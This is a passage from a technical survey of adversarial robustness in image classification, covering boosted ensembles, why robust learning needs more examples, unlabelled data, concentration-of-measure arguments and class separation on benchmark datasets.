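Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale (2021), in *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness*, applied boosting to image classifiers. For two labels, their theorem requires a learner that is robust on clearly more than half of the training examples, by weight, however they are weighted. Some weighted vote of the learner's classifiers then labels every training example correctly under every attack. The theorem does not cover new examples, and they left out bounds for those because known bounds for deep networks are far too loose.

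The practical method adds up the scores of five small networks, trained one after another. Each network starts from the previous one's weights, and a high initial learning rate pushes it towards a different solution. To save memory and time, training perturbs only the newest network's input and keeps the earlier networks' scores fixed at their values for the original image. A real attack changes the input of all five networks at once, so the theorem does not apply to the resulting ensemble.

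The baseline was a single larger network adversarially trained with PGD. The number in a ResNet's name is its number of layers. The evaluation used 20 steps of PGD from ten random starting points.

| Dataset and radius | Single network | Robust accuracy | Boosted ensemble | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | ResNet-110 | 91.4% | Five ResNet-18s | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNet-110 | 46% | Five ResNet-32s | 47.4% |
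| ImageNet, 8/255 | ResNet-50 | 11% | Five ResNet-32s | 14% |

Training the ensembles took a fraction of the time, but the gains in robustness were small and depended on the base network. With five ResNet-20s, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 45.6%, slightly below the single network's. Abernethy and colleagues also boosted networks for randomized smoothing, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 1 rose from 38% to 39.07%.

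*Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) weakens the condition on the base classifiers. For two labels, the condition is only that for every weighting of the perturbed points, some base classifier is right on slightly more than half of the total weight. The three classifiers A, B and C from the section on the 2019 proof meet this condition. No two are wrong at the same point, so for any weighting at least one has a weighted error of at most 1/3. They fail the condition of Abernethy and colleagues because none is robust on the example.

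Zhang and colleagues proved that, under a milder condition, no boosting method can guarantee perfect robust accuracy on the training set. Their algorithm, MRBoost, seeks the ensemble with the largest margin at the worst perturbation of the worst training example. The margin is the share of votes for the correct label minus the largest share for any wrong label. The ensemble's margin approaches the best possible one at a rate of about n/√T, where n is the number of pixel values and T is the number of rounds. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the bound is uninformative until T is well above nine million.

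The experiments used five rounds. In the version for networks, each new network trains on the perturbations that most damage the whole ensemble, including the new network itself. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, under 20 steps of PGD.

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First ResNet-18 of the MRBoost ensemble | 81.34% | 51.92% |
| Five ResNet-18s trained together | 82.61% | 51.73% |
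| One ResNet-152 | 82.67% | 52.32% |
| Five ResNet-18s, method of Abernethy and colleagues | 82.78% | 53.28% |
| Five ResNet-18s, MRBoost | 86.16% | 54.42% |

Training the five networks one after another worked better than training them together, so the extra weights don't explain the whole gain. But the four additional networks raised robust accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, and nearly half of the attacks still succeeded.

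The choice of attack could matter more than this difference. In the same paper, one defence for single networks scored 58.99% under 20 steps of PGD but 44.04% under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. Zhang and colleagues broke a boosting-inspired ensemble defence from 2020, and they note that stronger attacks had already defeated many other ensemble defences.

### Boosting or bagging?

Boosting rounds must run in sequence, so if training a network takes a day, a 30-round cascade takes a month, however many machines are available. Bagging could train 30 networks on 30 machines in a day. Montasser cites a 2024 result that rules out parallelising boosting in general.

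| Method | What the starting learner must provide | Number of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction from an ordinary learner | Low error on any mixture of perturbed points | Order of (log m + log\|U\|)² |
| β-RoBoost | Low ordinary error, and robustness at radius 2r on a fraction β of any data | ln(2/ε)/β |
| Bagging | Robustness at radius r on all of its training examples | Order of d* |

Bagging needs the best performance on the training data, because its proof in the realizable setting assumes that RERM leaves no training example open to attack. Adversarial training does not quite achieve this, since the CIFAR-10 network mentioned earlier reached only 96% robust accuracy on its training images. Boosting can start from much weaker classifiers, but the learner must keep succeeding as the data become harder, whereas bagging trains only on random resamples of the original data.

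Bagging and boosting also respond differently to shared mistakes. Abernethy and colleagues point to earlier evidence that an adversarial example for one network often fools others trained independently. A bagged vote of such networks would fail on those inputs, and adding more networks would not help. Boosting increases the weight of these inputs, so a later network may classify them correctly.

For the agnostic setting, Montasser combines bagging and boosting by boosting the bagged vote. This takes on the order of log m sequential rounds, and all the RERM calls within each round run in parallel. The experiments of 2021 and 2022 compared boosted ensembles with larger networks and with each other, so they don't show how a bagged ensemble would perform for the same computing time.

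## Why do some data distributions demand more examples for robustness?

On some distributions, an accurate classifier can be learned from few examples because small errors in its weights mostly cancel out on a random input. An adversary can make the same errors add up, so a robust classifier needs more precise weights, which take more examples to learn. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a distribution simple enough to work through by hand.

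### Two Gaussian classes

Each input has n coordinates, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input equals yμ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, where μ is a vector of length √n whose direction the learner doesn't know. In the example below, every coordinate of μ is 1 or −1. The adversary can shift each coordinate of the input by up to r.

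A natural learner multiplies each training input by its label, which turns it into μ plus noise, and averages the results to get a weight vector w. It then labels a new input x by the sign of w·x. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, give exact formulas for the errors of such a classifier. If Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, then

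ordinary error = Q( w·μ / (σ‖w‖₂) )

robust risk = Q( (w·μ − r‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) ).

They differ only by r‖w‖₁, the most that this attack can move a linear classifier's total.

Suppose n = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with σ = 5 and r = 1/4. A weight learned from a single example has a signal of size 1 and noise about five times as large. The noise mostly cancels in w·μ, which is typically about 3,072. The total for a new input varies around this margin with a standard deviation of about 1,400, so the classifier misclassifies only 1.5% of inputs. But the noise doesn't cancel in ‖w‖₁, which adds up absolute values, so an attack can lower the total by about 3,120, more than the margin. Averaging ten examples leaves w·μ at about 3,072 but cuts the attack's effect to about 1,160.

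| Examples averaged | Ordinary error | Robust risk at r = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 51% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 21% |
| 5 | below 0.001% | 1% |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 0.01% |

A learner that knew μ would have practically zero robust risk, so a robust classifier exists here and the only difficulty is finding it.

The increase from one example to five is small, but it grows with the number of coordinates. The average withstands a typical attack once r√(1 + σ²/m) is below 1, which for small r means that m must be at least about r²σ². One example is enough for accuracy as long as σ² is at most a small multiple of √n. At the upper end of that range, robustness takes on the order of r²√n examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many are enough for a robust risk of 1% when r is between n^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. For smaller r, one example is enough.

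They also proved that no other learner can do much better, even with a nonlinear classifier. With fewer than about r²√n/log n examples, the expected robust risk is at least (1 − 1/n)/2, which is nearly the risk of a classifier that gives every input the same label.

The proof of this lower bound draws μ itself at random from a Gaussian distribution. After m examples, the learner's best guess at μ is some vector v. As far as the learner can tell, new inputs with label +1 are spread around v and those with label −1 around −v. When m is small, every coordinate of v is smaller than r, so the adversary can subtract v from the first group and add it to the second. Both groups are then spread around zero in the same way, so no classifier can tell them apart. The adversary doesn't need to know the classifier, and it uses the same perturbation for every input with a given label.

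The lower bound's explicit constants are too loose to tell us much about images. It rules out learning from fewer than r²σ²/(8 ln n) examples, which is 0.02 in the case above. With r = 1/4 and the most noise that still allows 1% error from one example, it doesn't rule out learning from a single example until n reaches about 26 million. For ordinary image sizes, the evidence that robustness takes more examples comes from formulas like those above and from experiments. When Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. They note that the bound might not apply to real images if they contain less noise than the model, or if the learner already knows something about μ.

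### A nonlinear step that removes the gap

In a second model, every coordinate is either 1 or −1, like a pixel that is fully white or fully black. The two classes have opposite templates, and each coordinate of an input matches its class's template with probability 1/2 + τ. One example is again enough for an accurate linear classifier. For 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST handwritten digit, a match probability of 73% per pixel guarantees an ordinary error of at most 1%, except in a tiny fraction of cases.

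Learning a robust linear classifier again takes roughly √n examples, up to logarithmic factors, when r is about as large as τ. If r exceeds 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust risk of at least 1/6, however much data the learner has. But rounding each coordinate to the nearer of 1 and −1 before classifying undoes any attack with r below 1, so the linear classifier learned from a single example becomes robust without further data. With the 784-pixel figures, no linear classifier is robust at r = 0.8, while the classifier with rounding has a robust risk of at most 1%.

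Schmidt and colleagues tested this idea by fixing a network's first layer so that it did the thresholding. On MNIST, whose images are nearly black and white, the network needed significantly fewer examples to become robust. The original network could have learned the same layer, so the gain didn't come from extra capacity. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference. Two distributions that are equally easy for ordinary learning can therefore require very different amounts of data for robustness.

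### Why this doesn't contradict the worst-case theorem

The 2026 theorem compares the two tasks only on the hardest distribution for each, whereas Schmidt and colleagues compared them on one easy distribution. For halfspaces in n dimensions, which have VC dimension n + 1, the two results fit together as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Task | Two Gaussian classes | Hardest distribution |
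|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 1 | n/ε |
| Robust learning | r²√n | n/ε |

On the Gaussian classes, standard and robust learning both need far fewer examples than in the worst case, but robust learning needs more than standard learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri call their result striking because robustness was already known to require more examples in the Gaussian model.

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues left open whether on the order of n examples are enough to learn a halfspace robustly. Cullina and colleagues showed the same year that they are, because an attack does not change the VC dimension of halfspaces.

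### When the classes are far apart

The overlap between the Gaussian classes might explain why robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, note that in a general analysis of Gaussian classes, the gap depends on how much the lowest robust risk exceeds the lowest ordinary risk. They therefore studied data on which some linear classifier has zero robust risk at radius r, which makes both the lowest robust risk and the lowest ordinary risk zero.

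Robust learning can still require more examples than ordinary learning when a hyperplane separates the classes. Let m be the number of training examples, n the number of coordinates, and ρ the diameter of the data divided by the margin, which is the Euclidean distance from the best separating hyperplane to the nearest input. The classifier with the largest margin has an expected ordinary error of order ρ²/m, regardless of n. But for any learner, any m and any fixed ρ above 20, some separated distribution makes the expected robust risk at least of order n/m. This lower bound holds for attacks in every ℓ_p norm with p > 1, including those that limit the change to each pixel.

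In the hard distributions, the gap between the two classes is exactly as wide as robustness to the attack requires. Many hyperplanes separate the classes, but only one leaves a distance of r on both sides. To find it, the learner needs examples close to the edge of each class, and the number of examples it needs grows with n. Learning a classifier that is only accurate doesn't require such examples, so it is much easier on these distributions than robust learning, which is as hard as the worst case for halfspaces.

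If the classes are further apart than the attack requires, the dependence on n disappears. Bhattacharjee and colleagues combined adversarial training with the perceptron, a classic algorithm for linear classifiers.

1. Start with the weight vector w = 0.
2. For each training example (x, y), find the perturbation z of x that is worst for the current w.
3. If w mislabels z, add yz to w.

The perceptron is an online learner whose number of mistakes depends only on the ratio of the data's diameter to its margin. For robust learning, both are measured on the perturbed inputs, so the margin is what remains after the worst attack. If ρ_r is this ratio, the expected robust risk with m training examples is at most of order ρ_r²/m.

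The robust margin can shrink quickly as the attack grows. Suppose CIFAR-10-sized inputs have a margin of 2. An attack of 4/255 per pixel can move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.87, which could leave a robust margin of 1.13. If we ignore the slightly larger diameter, the bound on the number of examples is then about three times what it is without an attack. At 8/255, the distance is up to 1.74 and the robust margin could fall to 0.26, which raises the factor to about 59. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that many real tasks appear to have well-separated classes, but these bounds depend on how far the separation exceeds the attack.

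### Replacing labels with unlabelled inputs

In the Gaussian model, the extra examples don't need labels. Carmon and colleagues proved this for self-training, an old method that trains a classifier on the labelled examples, uses it to label the unlabelled inputs, and trains again on the result.

Some of these pseudo-labels are wrong, but the errors do little harm. If a third are wrong, the correct ones contribute 2μ/3 to the average and the wrong ones contribute −μ/3, so the average is roughly μ/3 plus noise that shrinks as the number of inputs grows. A linear classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of its weights, so μ/3 works as well as μ.

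Suppose that m₀ labelled examples are enough for an ordinary error of 1/3. When r²√(n/m₀) is large enough, Carmon and colleagues bring the robust risk down to 0.1% with

- 4m₀r²√(n/m₀) labelled examples, or
- m₀ labelled examples and 288m₀r²√(n/m₀) unlabelled inputs.

The constant is 72 times as large, but the number of labels no longer grows with n. The learner needs more unlabelled inputs when some of them are irrelevant. If only half belong to either class and the rest are noise, it needs twice as many relevant inputs, and so four times as many in total.

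Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues independently proved a similar theorem in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019). When one example is enough for accuracy, one label and on the order of r²√n unlabelled inputs give a robust risk of at most 1%.

Both groups then tried the method on networks, using adversarial training in the final step. The table compares the robust accuracy of a network trained only on the labelled images, one also trained on unlabelled images, and one also trained on those extra images with their true labels.

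| Experiment | Labelled images only | With unlabelled images | With their true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Uesato and colleagues, SVHN, 0.01 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| Carmon and colleagues, SVHN, 4/255 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |

In the first row, the networks had labels for only 4,000 images. Most of the benefit came from the extra images themselves, as the theorems suggest.

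Carmon and colleagues supplemented the CIFAR-10 training set with 500,000 images that a classifier selected as relevant from 80 Million Tiny Images. Their robust accuracy at 8/255 was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier method without extra data. They also raised certified accuracy at 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%. Uesato and colleagues used the same collection and raised the best result under a stronger attack from 52.58% to 56.30%. The extra data improved robustness only when combined with a training method that aimed at it. When Carmon and colleagues used the 500,000 images for ordinary self-training, the network reached 96.4% ordinary accuracy but 0% robust accuracy.

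### How many labels are necessary in general?

*A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) addresses the same question without assuming a particular distribution. In the realizable setting, the number of labels needed depends on VC_U instead of the VC dimension d. VC_U is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way while keeping the label constant across each point's perturbation set. VC_U is never larger than d, and it equals d when the adversary can't change anything.

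VC_U can also be far smaller than d. Suppose there are k of the earlier triples, in which a_i always gets the label 1, b_i always gets 0, and c_i, midway between them, can get either, so d = k. The adversary can move any point to its immediate neighbours. No classifier can give all of U(a_i) the label 0 or all of U(b_i) the label 1, and none gives all of U(c_i) a single label, so VC_U = 0. To label the points c_i robustly, the learner must find out whether a_i or b_i occurs in each triple, which takes on the order of k unlabelled inputs.

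The general algorithm works like self-training. In its first stage, the learner can ignore a classifier's behavior at any input where an attack would change its answer, because the perfectly robust classifier has no such inputs in the data. What remains of the class has VC dimension VC_U, so about VC_U/ε labels, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for a small ordinary error. The learner then labels a larger set of inputs and passes them to a supervised robust learner. This second set must be as large as the sample the supervised learner would need, which is at most of order d/ε for fixed δ by the 2026 theorem. The algorithm therefore uses about as much data in total as supervised robust learning, but most of it needs no labels. Ordinary PAC learning has no comparable reduction in labels.

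The saving is smaller when no member of H is perfectly robust. If the lowest robust risk in H is η, about VC_U/ε² labels are enough to reach 3η + ε. With only on the order of VC_U labels, no learner can guarantee much less than 1.5η. For η = 0.10, this places the achievable risk between about 15% and 30%. To reach η + ε, a learner may need as many labels as a lower bound for supervised learning, which can be arbitrarily larger than VC_U.

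### Smooth boundaries without a fixed class

The results so far compare a learner with the best member of a class such as halfspaces. Nonparametric statistics instead assumes only that the probability of label 1 varies smoothly with the input. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, found the best possible rates in this setting for attacks bounded in Euclidean distance. They measure how far a classifier's robust risk exceeds the lowest ordinary risk any classifier could achieve.

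Two numbers describe the data. The smoothness β is higher when the probability of label 1 changes more gradually, and the margin exponent α is higher when fewer inputs have a probability close to 1/2. If the smoothness is the same in every direction and αβ < 1, the smallest worst-case excess is, up to a constant factor,

m^(−β(1+α)/(2β+n)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

The first term is the rate for ordinary learning, and the attack doesn't change it. The second term doesn't contain m, so in the worst case over these distributions, robustness adds error that no amount of data, or even exact knowledge of the distribution, can remove. When αβ > 1, this error is proportional to r. If the smoothness varies by direction, the second term depends on the roughest direction, while the first depends on a kind of average over all directions.

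The second term comes from small islands where the more likely label differs from that of the surroundings. Consider an island of width h on a line. On the island, the probability of label 1 can differ from 1/2 by only about h^β, so a classifier that ignores the island adds about h^(β+1) to its ordinary error. A classifier that gives the island its own label has a boundary on each side, and the adversary can change the predicted label of any input within r of a boundary, which adds about r to the error under attack. Ignoring the island is therefore better if h is below about r^(1/(β+1)). For β = 1 and r = 0.01, a robust classifier should ignore islands narrower than about 0.1, ten times the attack radius.

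The best classifier for ordinary accuracy may not be the best under attack. For example, with n = 1, β = 1, α = 1/2, a million examples and r = 0.001, the lowest possible excess under attack is about 0.0056, ignoring constants, but a learner that must also achieve the best ordinary rate can't get below about 0.01.

Zhang and colleagues also built a classifier that sets its degree of smoothing based on its adversarial error on held-out data. On 569 breast tumour cases with three features each, its test error averaged 6.4% over a range of attack radii, compared with 6.8% for a network trained with PGD. With thousands of features, the first term in the formula would shrink too slowly to be useful. For 3,072 pixels and the same α and β, halving it would take about 10^617 times as many examples.

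## Does a robust classifier exist for realistic data?

For four standard benchmarks, a classifier exists that labels nearly every image correctly under every attack within the usual radii. Nobody knows whether such a classifier exists for the populations those images came from. The question matters because the learnability theorems guarantee only a robust risk close to the lowest in H, which may be high. In 2018, several papers argued that in high dimensions, vulnerability to adversarial examples is unavoidable for broad families of problems, whatever the hypothesis class or training method.

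### Errors near almost every point of a sphere

The argument uses concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost all of the volume lies close to any set that isn't very small. For example, on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, a random point's height above the equator has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. In 500 dimensions this is 0.045, so 97% of the sphere lies within 0.1 of the equator. By comparison, two random points are typically 1.41 apart.

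Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of this sphere. A classical isoperimetric inequality implies that the errors are furthest from the other points on average when they form a cap around one pole. But in 500 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the sphere extends down to a height of 0.10 above the equator. A typical point is near the equator, so it is only about 0.10 from an error.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved that the average distance to the nearest error is at most about t/√n, where t is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability equal to the error rate. The table gives this limit for several values of the dimension n, and the last two are those of a CIFAR-10 image and a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

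| Error rate | n = 100 | n = 500 | n = 3,072 | n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.067 | 0.010 |
| One in a million | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.086 | 0.012 |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the theorem on two classes in 500 dimensions, spread over concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points. But an attack that moved points only along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. For an error rate of one in 10 million, the theorem limits this average distance to 0.23.

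A perfectly robust classifier for this problem is nonetheless easy to write down. It measures an input's distance from the centre and puts the cut-off at 1.15, so no perturbation shorter than 0.15 can cause an error. The theorem doesn't apply to this classifier because it makes no errors. Learning such a classifier from data is harder. Gilmer and colleagues found that a network with a quadratic activation learned a perfect boundary when it received fresh data throughout training. When trained on only a million examples, it made no errors on 20 million random points but still had adversarial examples.

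The choice of method also matters. Points on the outer sphere are typically 1.84 apart but only 1.64 from points on the inner sphere, so a nearest-neighbour classifier misclassifies points on the outer sphere. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses the regularity of these distances to build a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data.

### The general theorem

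*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to any space in which probability concentrates. Let α(b) be the largest share of the space that can lie further than b from a set of probability at least 1/2. If a classifier's error rate exceeds α(b₁), an adversary with radius b₁ can reach an error from more than half of all inputs. An adversary with radius b₁ + b₂ can reach one from at least a share 1 − α(b₂) of inputs.

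The first step is a proof by contradiction. Suppose at least half of the space were further than b₁ from every error. Then all but a share α(b₁) of the space would lie within b₁ of that half. The errors make up more than α(b₁) of the space, so at least one would lie within b₁ of that half, which contradicts the assumption. The second step applies the definition of α again, to the set of inputs within b₁ of an error.

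The theorem covers spheres, Gaussian distributions, uniform distributions on a cube, and inputs made of independent features. Suppose an input has 10,000 independent features and the classifier errs on 1% of inputs. An adversary who can replace any 304 features can then reach an error from at least 99% of inputs. But pixels are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether the distribution of images is concentrated in this sense.

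They also used the true-label definition of failure, under which a perfect classifier has no errors for an adversary to reach. Their result therefore links robustness to accuracy but does not rule out a classifier that is both robust and accurate.

### When even a perfect classifier fails

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed this exception by using the original-label definition. They treat an image as a point in a cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1. Consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and let U be the highest density of that class relative to a uniform distribution. A random image from the class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance r, with probability at least

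1 − U·e^(−πr²)/(2πr).

Suppose ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, so that U = 10. At r = 1, the bound is 93% for every classifier. In 3,072 dimensions, two random points in the cube are about 23 apart, so a perturbation of size 1 is small.

The bound's weak point is U, the maximum density of a class. An attack of 8/255 per pixel can move a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, and at this radius the bound becomes uninformative once U exceeds about 146,000. In 3,072 dimensions, even a slightly concentrated class exceeds that threshold, such as one spread evenly over 99.6% of each pixel's range. In real images, neighbouring pixels have similar values, which makes U vastly larger.

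The bound is also weak when the limit on the attack applies to each pixel separately. Suppose images are uniformly random and the true label depends only on whether the first pixel is above 1/2. An adversary who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can fool a classifier that checks the first pixel only if that pixel is within 8/255 of 1/2, which happens for about 6% of images. So even uniformly distributed data need not be vulnerable to this kind of attack.

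If images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, U is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. Shafahi and colleagues reply that an adversary can first add a little noise, giving the class a positive volume, and then attack. But with little noise, the density stays enormous. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) instead explain fragility on such data by arguing that a classifier can learn the right labels on the surface and the wrong ones just off it, and that in high dimensions many directions lead off the surface. That would be a fault of the learned classifier, which a better one could avoid.

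### Does dimension itself cause fragility?

To separate the effect of dimension from that of image content, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits by replacing every pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that this doesn't change the best achievable robustness, except that Euclidean distances grow by a factor of b. Ordinary training nevertheless produced more fragile classifiers on the enlarged digits. With adversarial training, the distances at which attacks succeeded doubled each time the image's width doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best classifiers.

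Shafahi and colleagues then compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels with CIFAR-10, which has almost the same number of dimensions. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more fragile, with or without adversarial training. They attribute the difference mainly to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images.

Gilmer and colleagues checked how much concentration limits robustness on the original digits. They constructed a set that contains 1% of the images but whose average Euclidean distance from a random image is 6.59. An ordinary network's errors made up 0.7% of the images, yet their average distance was only 1.3. A theorem based only on the error rate therefore can't explain why the network's errors are so close, although the constructed set isn't the error set of any trained classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes the sphere result as a warning about geometry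 that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### Robustness requires classes with tiny volumes

Concentration also implies that data for which a robust classifier exists can occupy only a minute part of the space. If a classifier is robust on a set of inputs, every point within r of an input in the set must get the same label as that input, and in high dimensions this neighbourhood is far larger than the set itself. For example, increasing the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions from 10 to 11 multiplies its volume by about 10^127.

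Pal, Sulam and Vidal turned this observation into two conditions in 2023. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) restates both for attacks measured in Euclidean distance.

When the classes are equally common, a robust classifier can exist only if each class is localized, meaning that almost all of its probability lies in a set of very small volume. The allowed volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions, at a rate that depends on the attack radius.

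Strong localization, the sufficient condition, also requires the classes to be separated. Suppose an input from any class falls in that class's set with probability at least 1 − δ, and within 2r of another class's set with probability at most γ. Then a classifier that assigns every input to the nearest set has robust risk at most δ + γ, because if x lies in its own class's set and is more than 2r from the others, any perturbation of x within r is still closest to the right set.

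The two concentric spheres meet the sufficient condition with δ = γ = 0 for any radius below 0.15, because a sphere's surface has no volume and the two surfaces are 0.3 apart. Each sphere is strongly concentrated along its surface, so an imperfect classifier's errors lie close to most points. But each is also strongly localized in the surrounding space, so a perfect classifier can be robust.

The difficulty with real data is finding each class's set. Emmanouilidis and colleagues give explicit conditions for Gaussian classes, where each set is an ellipsoid around the class's mean. Pal and colleagues' general theorem doesn't provide a way to find the sets for photographs.

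### The 2026 study of image resolution

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested both localization and fragility on the same images at several resolutions. They used 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes, and 17,411 AI-generated images, each to be attributed to one of ten generators.

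To measure localization, they drew a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary most, and compared the box's volume with the whole cube's. For an average class of seeds, the typical side of the box was 45% of a pixel's range at 32 × 32 pixels and 5% at 96 × 96. With boxes this small, Shafahi and colleagues' bound falls below zero for every realistic attack. But part of this shrinkage may come from the method. An image at 96 × 96 pixels has 27,648 values, and the study's roughly 30,000 images per class came from rotating, cropping and otherwise altering a few hundred originals. With barely more images than dimensions, some sides of the box will be short however the full population is distributed.

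For the main experiment, they shrank each image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on a side. At each resolution they trained four kinds of network in four ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, and training on images cleaned by JPEG compression or by a denoising program. This gave 192 networks. They recorded how large a perturbation it took to fool each network on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly.

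The table gives the results for the most robust network in each case. The change per pixel is a root mean square calculated from the study's mean squared errors. The Euclidean distance combines the change over all pixels.

| Images | Per pixel, 64 × 64 | Per pixel, 400 × 400 | Euclidean, 64 × 64 | Euclidean, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.026 | 0.0066 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 0.018 | 0.0075 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
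| AI-generated | 0.0084 | 0.0018 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as resolution rises. The change needed per pixel did shrink, but the total Euclidean distance grew. If the larger images had simply been enlarged copies, fooling the best classifiers would have required the same change per pixel and 6.25 times the Euclidean distance. The distance actually grew only by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6, so the networks lost robustness relative to that benchmark.

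The same trend held when the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label. These attacks needed larger perturbations, but the difference shrank as the resolution increased.

These measurements are of trained networks, but whether a robust classifier exists depends on the best possible classifier. The enlarged digits are a reason for caution, since ordinary training produced less robust networks on them even though the limit on robustness had not changed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the data or the networks.

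### How far apart are the classes?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart images with different labels are in four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, which contains images from some of ImageNet's classes. For every image, they found the closest training image with a different label, where the distance between two images is the largest difference at any pixel. A robust classifier can exist for these images as long as the attack radius is less than half the smallest distance.

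| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Half the smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The margin is widest for Restricted ImageNet, where the classes are far enough apart that a classifier could withstand an attack 18 times the usual radius, and narrowest for SVHN, at 1.5 times. The SVHN figure excludes three of 73,257 images: two duplicates with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet also had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

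Yang and colleagues proved that whenever classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has zero robust risk at radius r. It assigns each input to the nearest class, as in the sufficient condition above. They also showed that rounding a function that changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance near the data produces this classifier. A network could in principle represent such a function.

Other datasets are less cleanly separated. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 datasets, and five of them contained examples with very similar features but different labels. In the worst case, separating the classes required removing 32% of the examples. The study counted classes as separate even at radii as small as 0.00001, which would protect against hardly any attack.

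### A lower bound from matching examples

When some examples conflict, optimal transport gives the lowest robust risk that any classifier can achieve. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the least total cost. Here, moving an example of one class onto an example of the other has cost 0 if the adversary can turn both into the same input, and cost 1 otherwise.

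For a finite dataset with two classes, this amounts to pairing up examples. If the adversary can turn two examples with different labels into the same input, every classifier fails on at least one of them. The largest number of such pairs that share no example is therefore a lower bound on the number of failures. The bound is exact because, by König's theorem, removing that many examples can eliminate every conflict. For the six points on a line at radius 2, only the inputs 3 and 6 conflict, so the bound is 1/6, which the best thresholds achieve.

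In 2019, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal used optimal transport to compute a lower bound on the robust error of any classifier on standard image datasets. Yang and colleagues report that this bound was zero at typical attack radii, which agrees with their own measurements. The bound is zero at attack radius r if no two images with different labels are within 2r of each other, because there are then no pairs to match.

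### Must accuracy fall as robustness rises?

Robust training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, and Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that this can be unavoidable. In their example, as Yang and colleagues describe it, one feature equals the label except for occasional flips, and many others are each weakly related to it.

Suppose the label is +1 or −1 and the first feature matches it 95% of the time. Each of the other 10,000 features equals 0.03 times the label plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time. One that adds up the weak features is right 99.9% of the time, because the noise mostly cancels.

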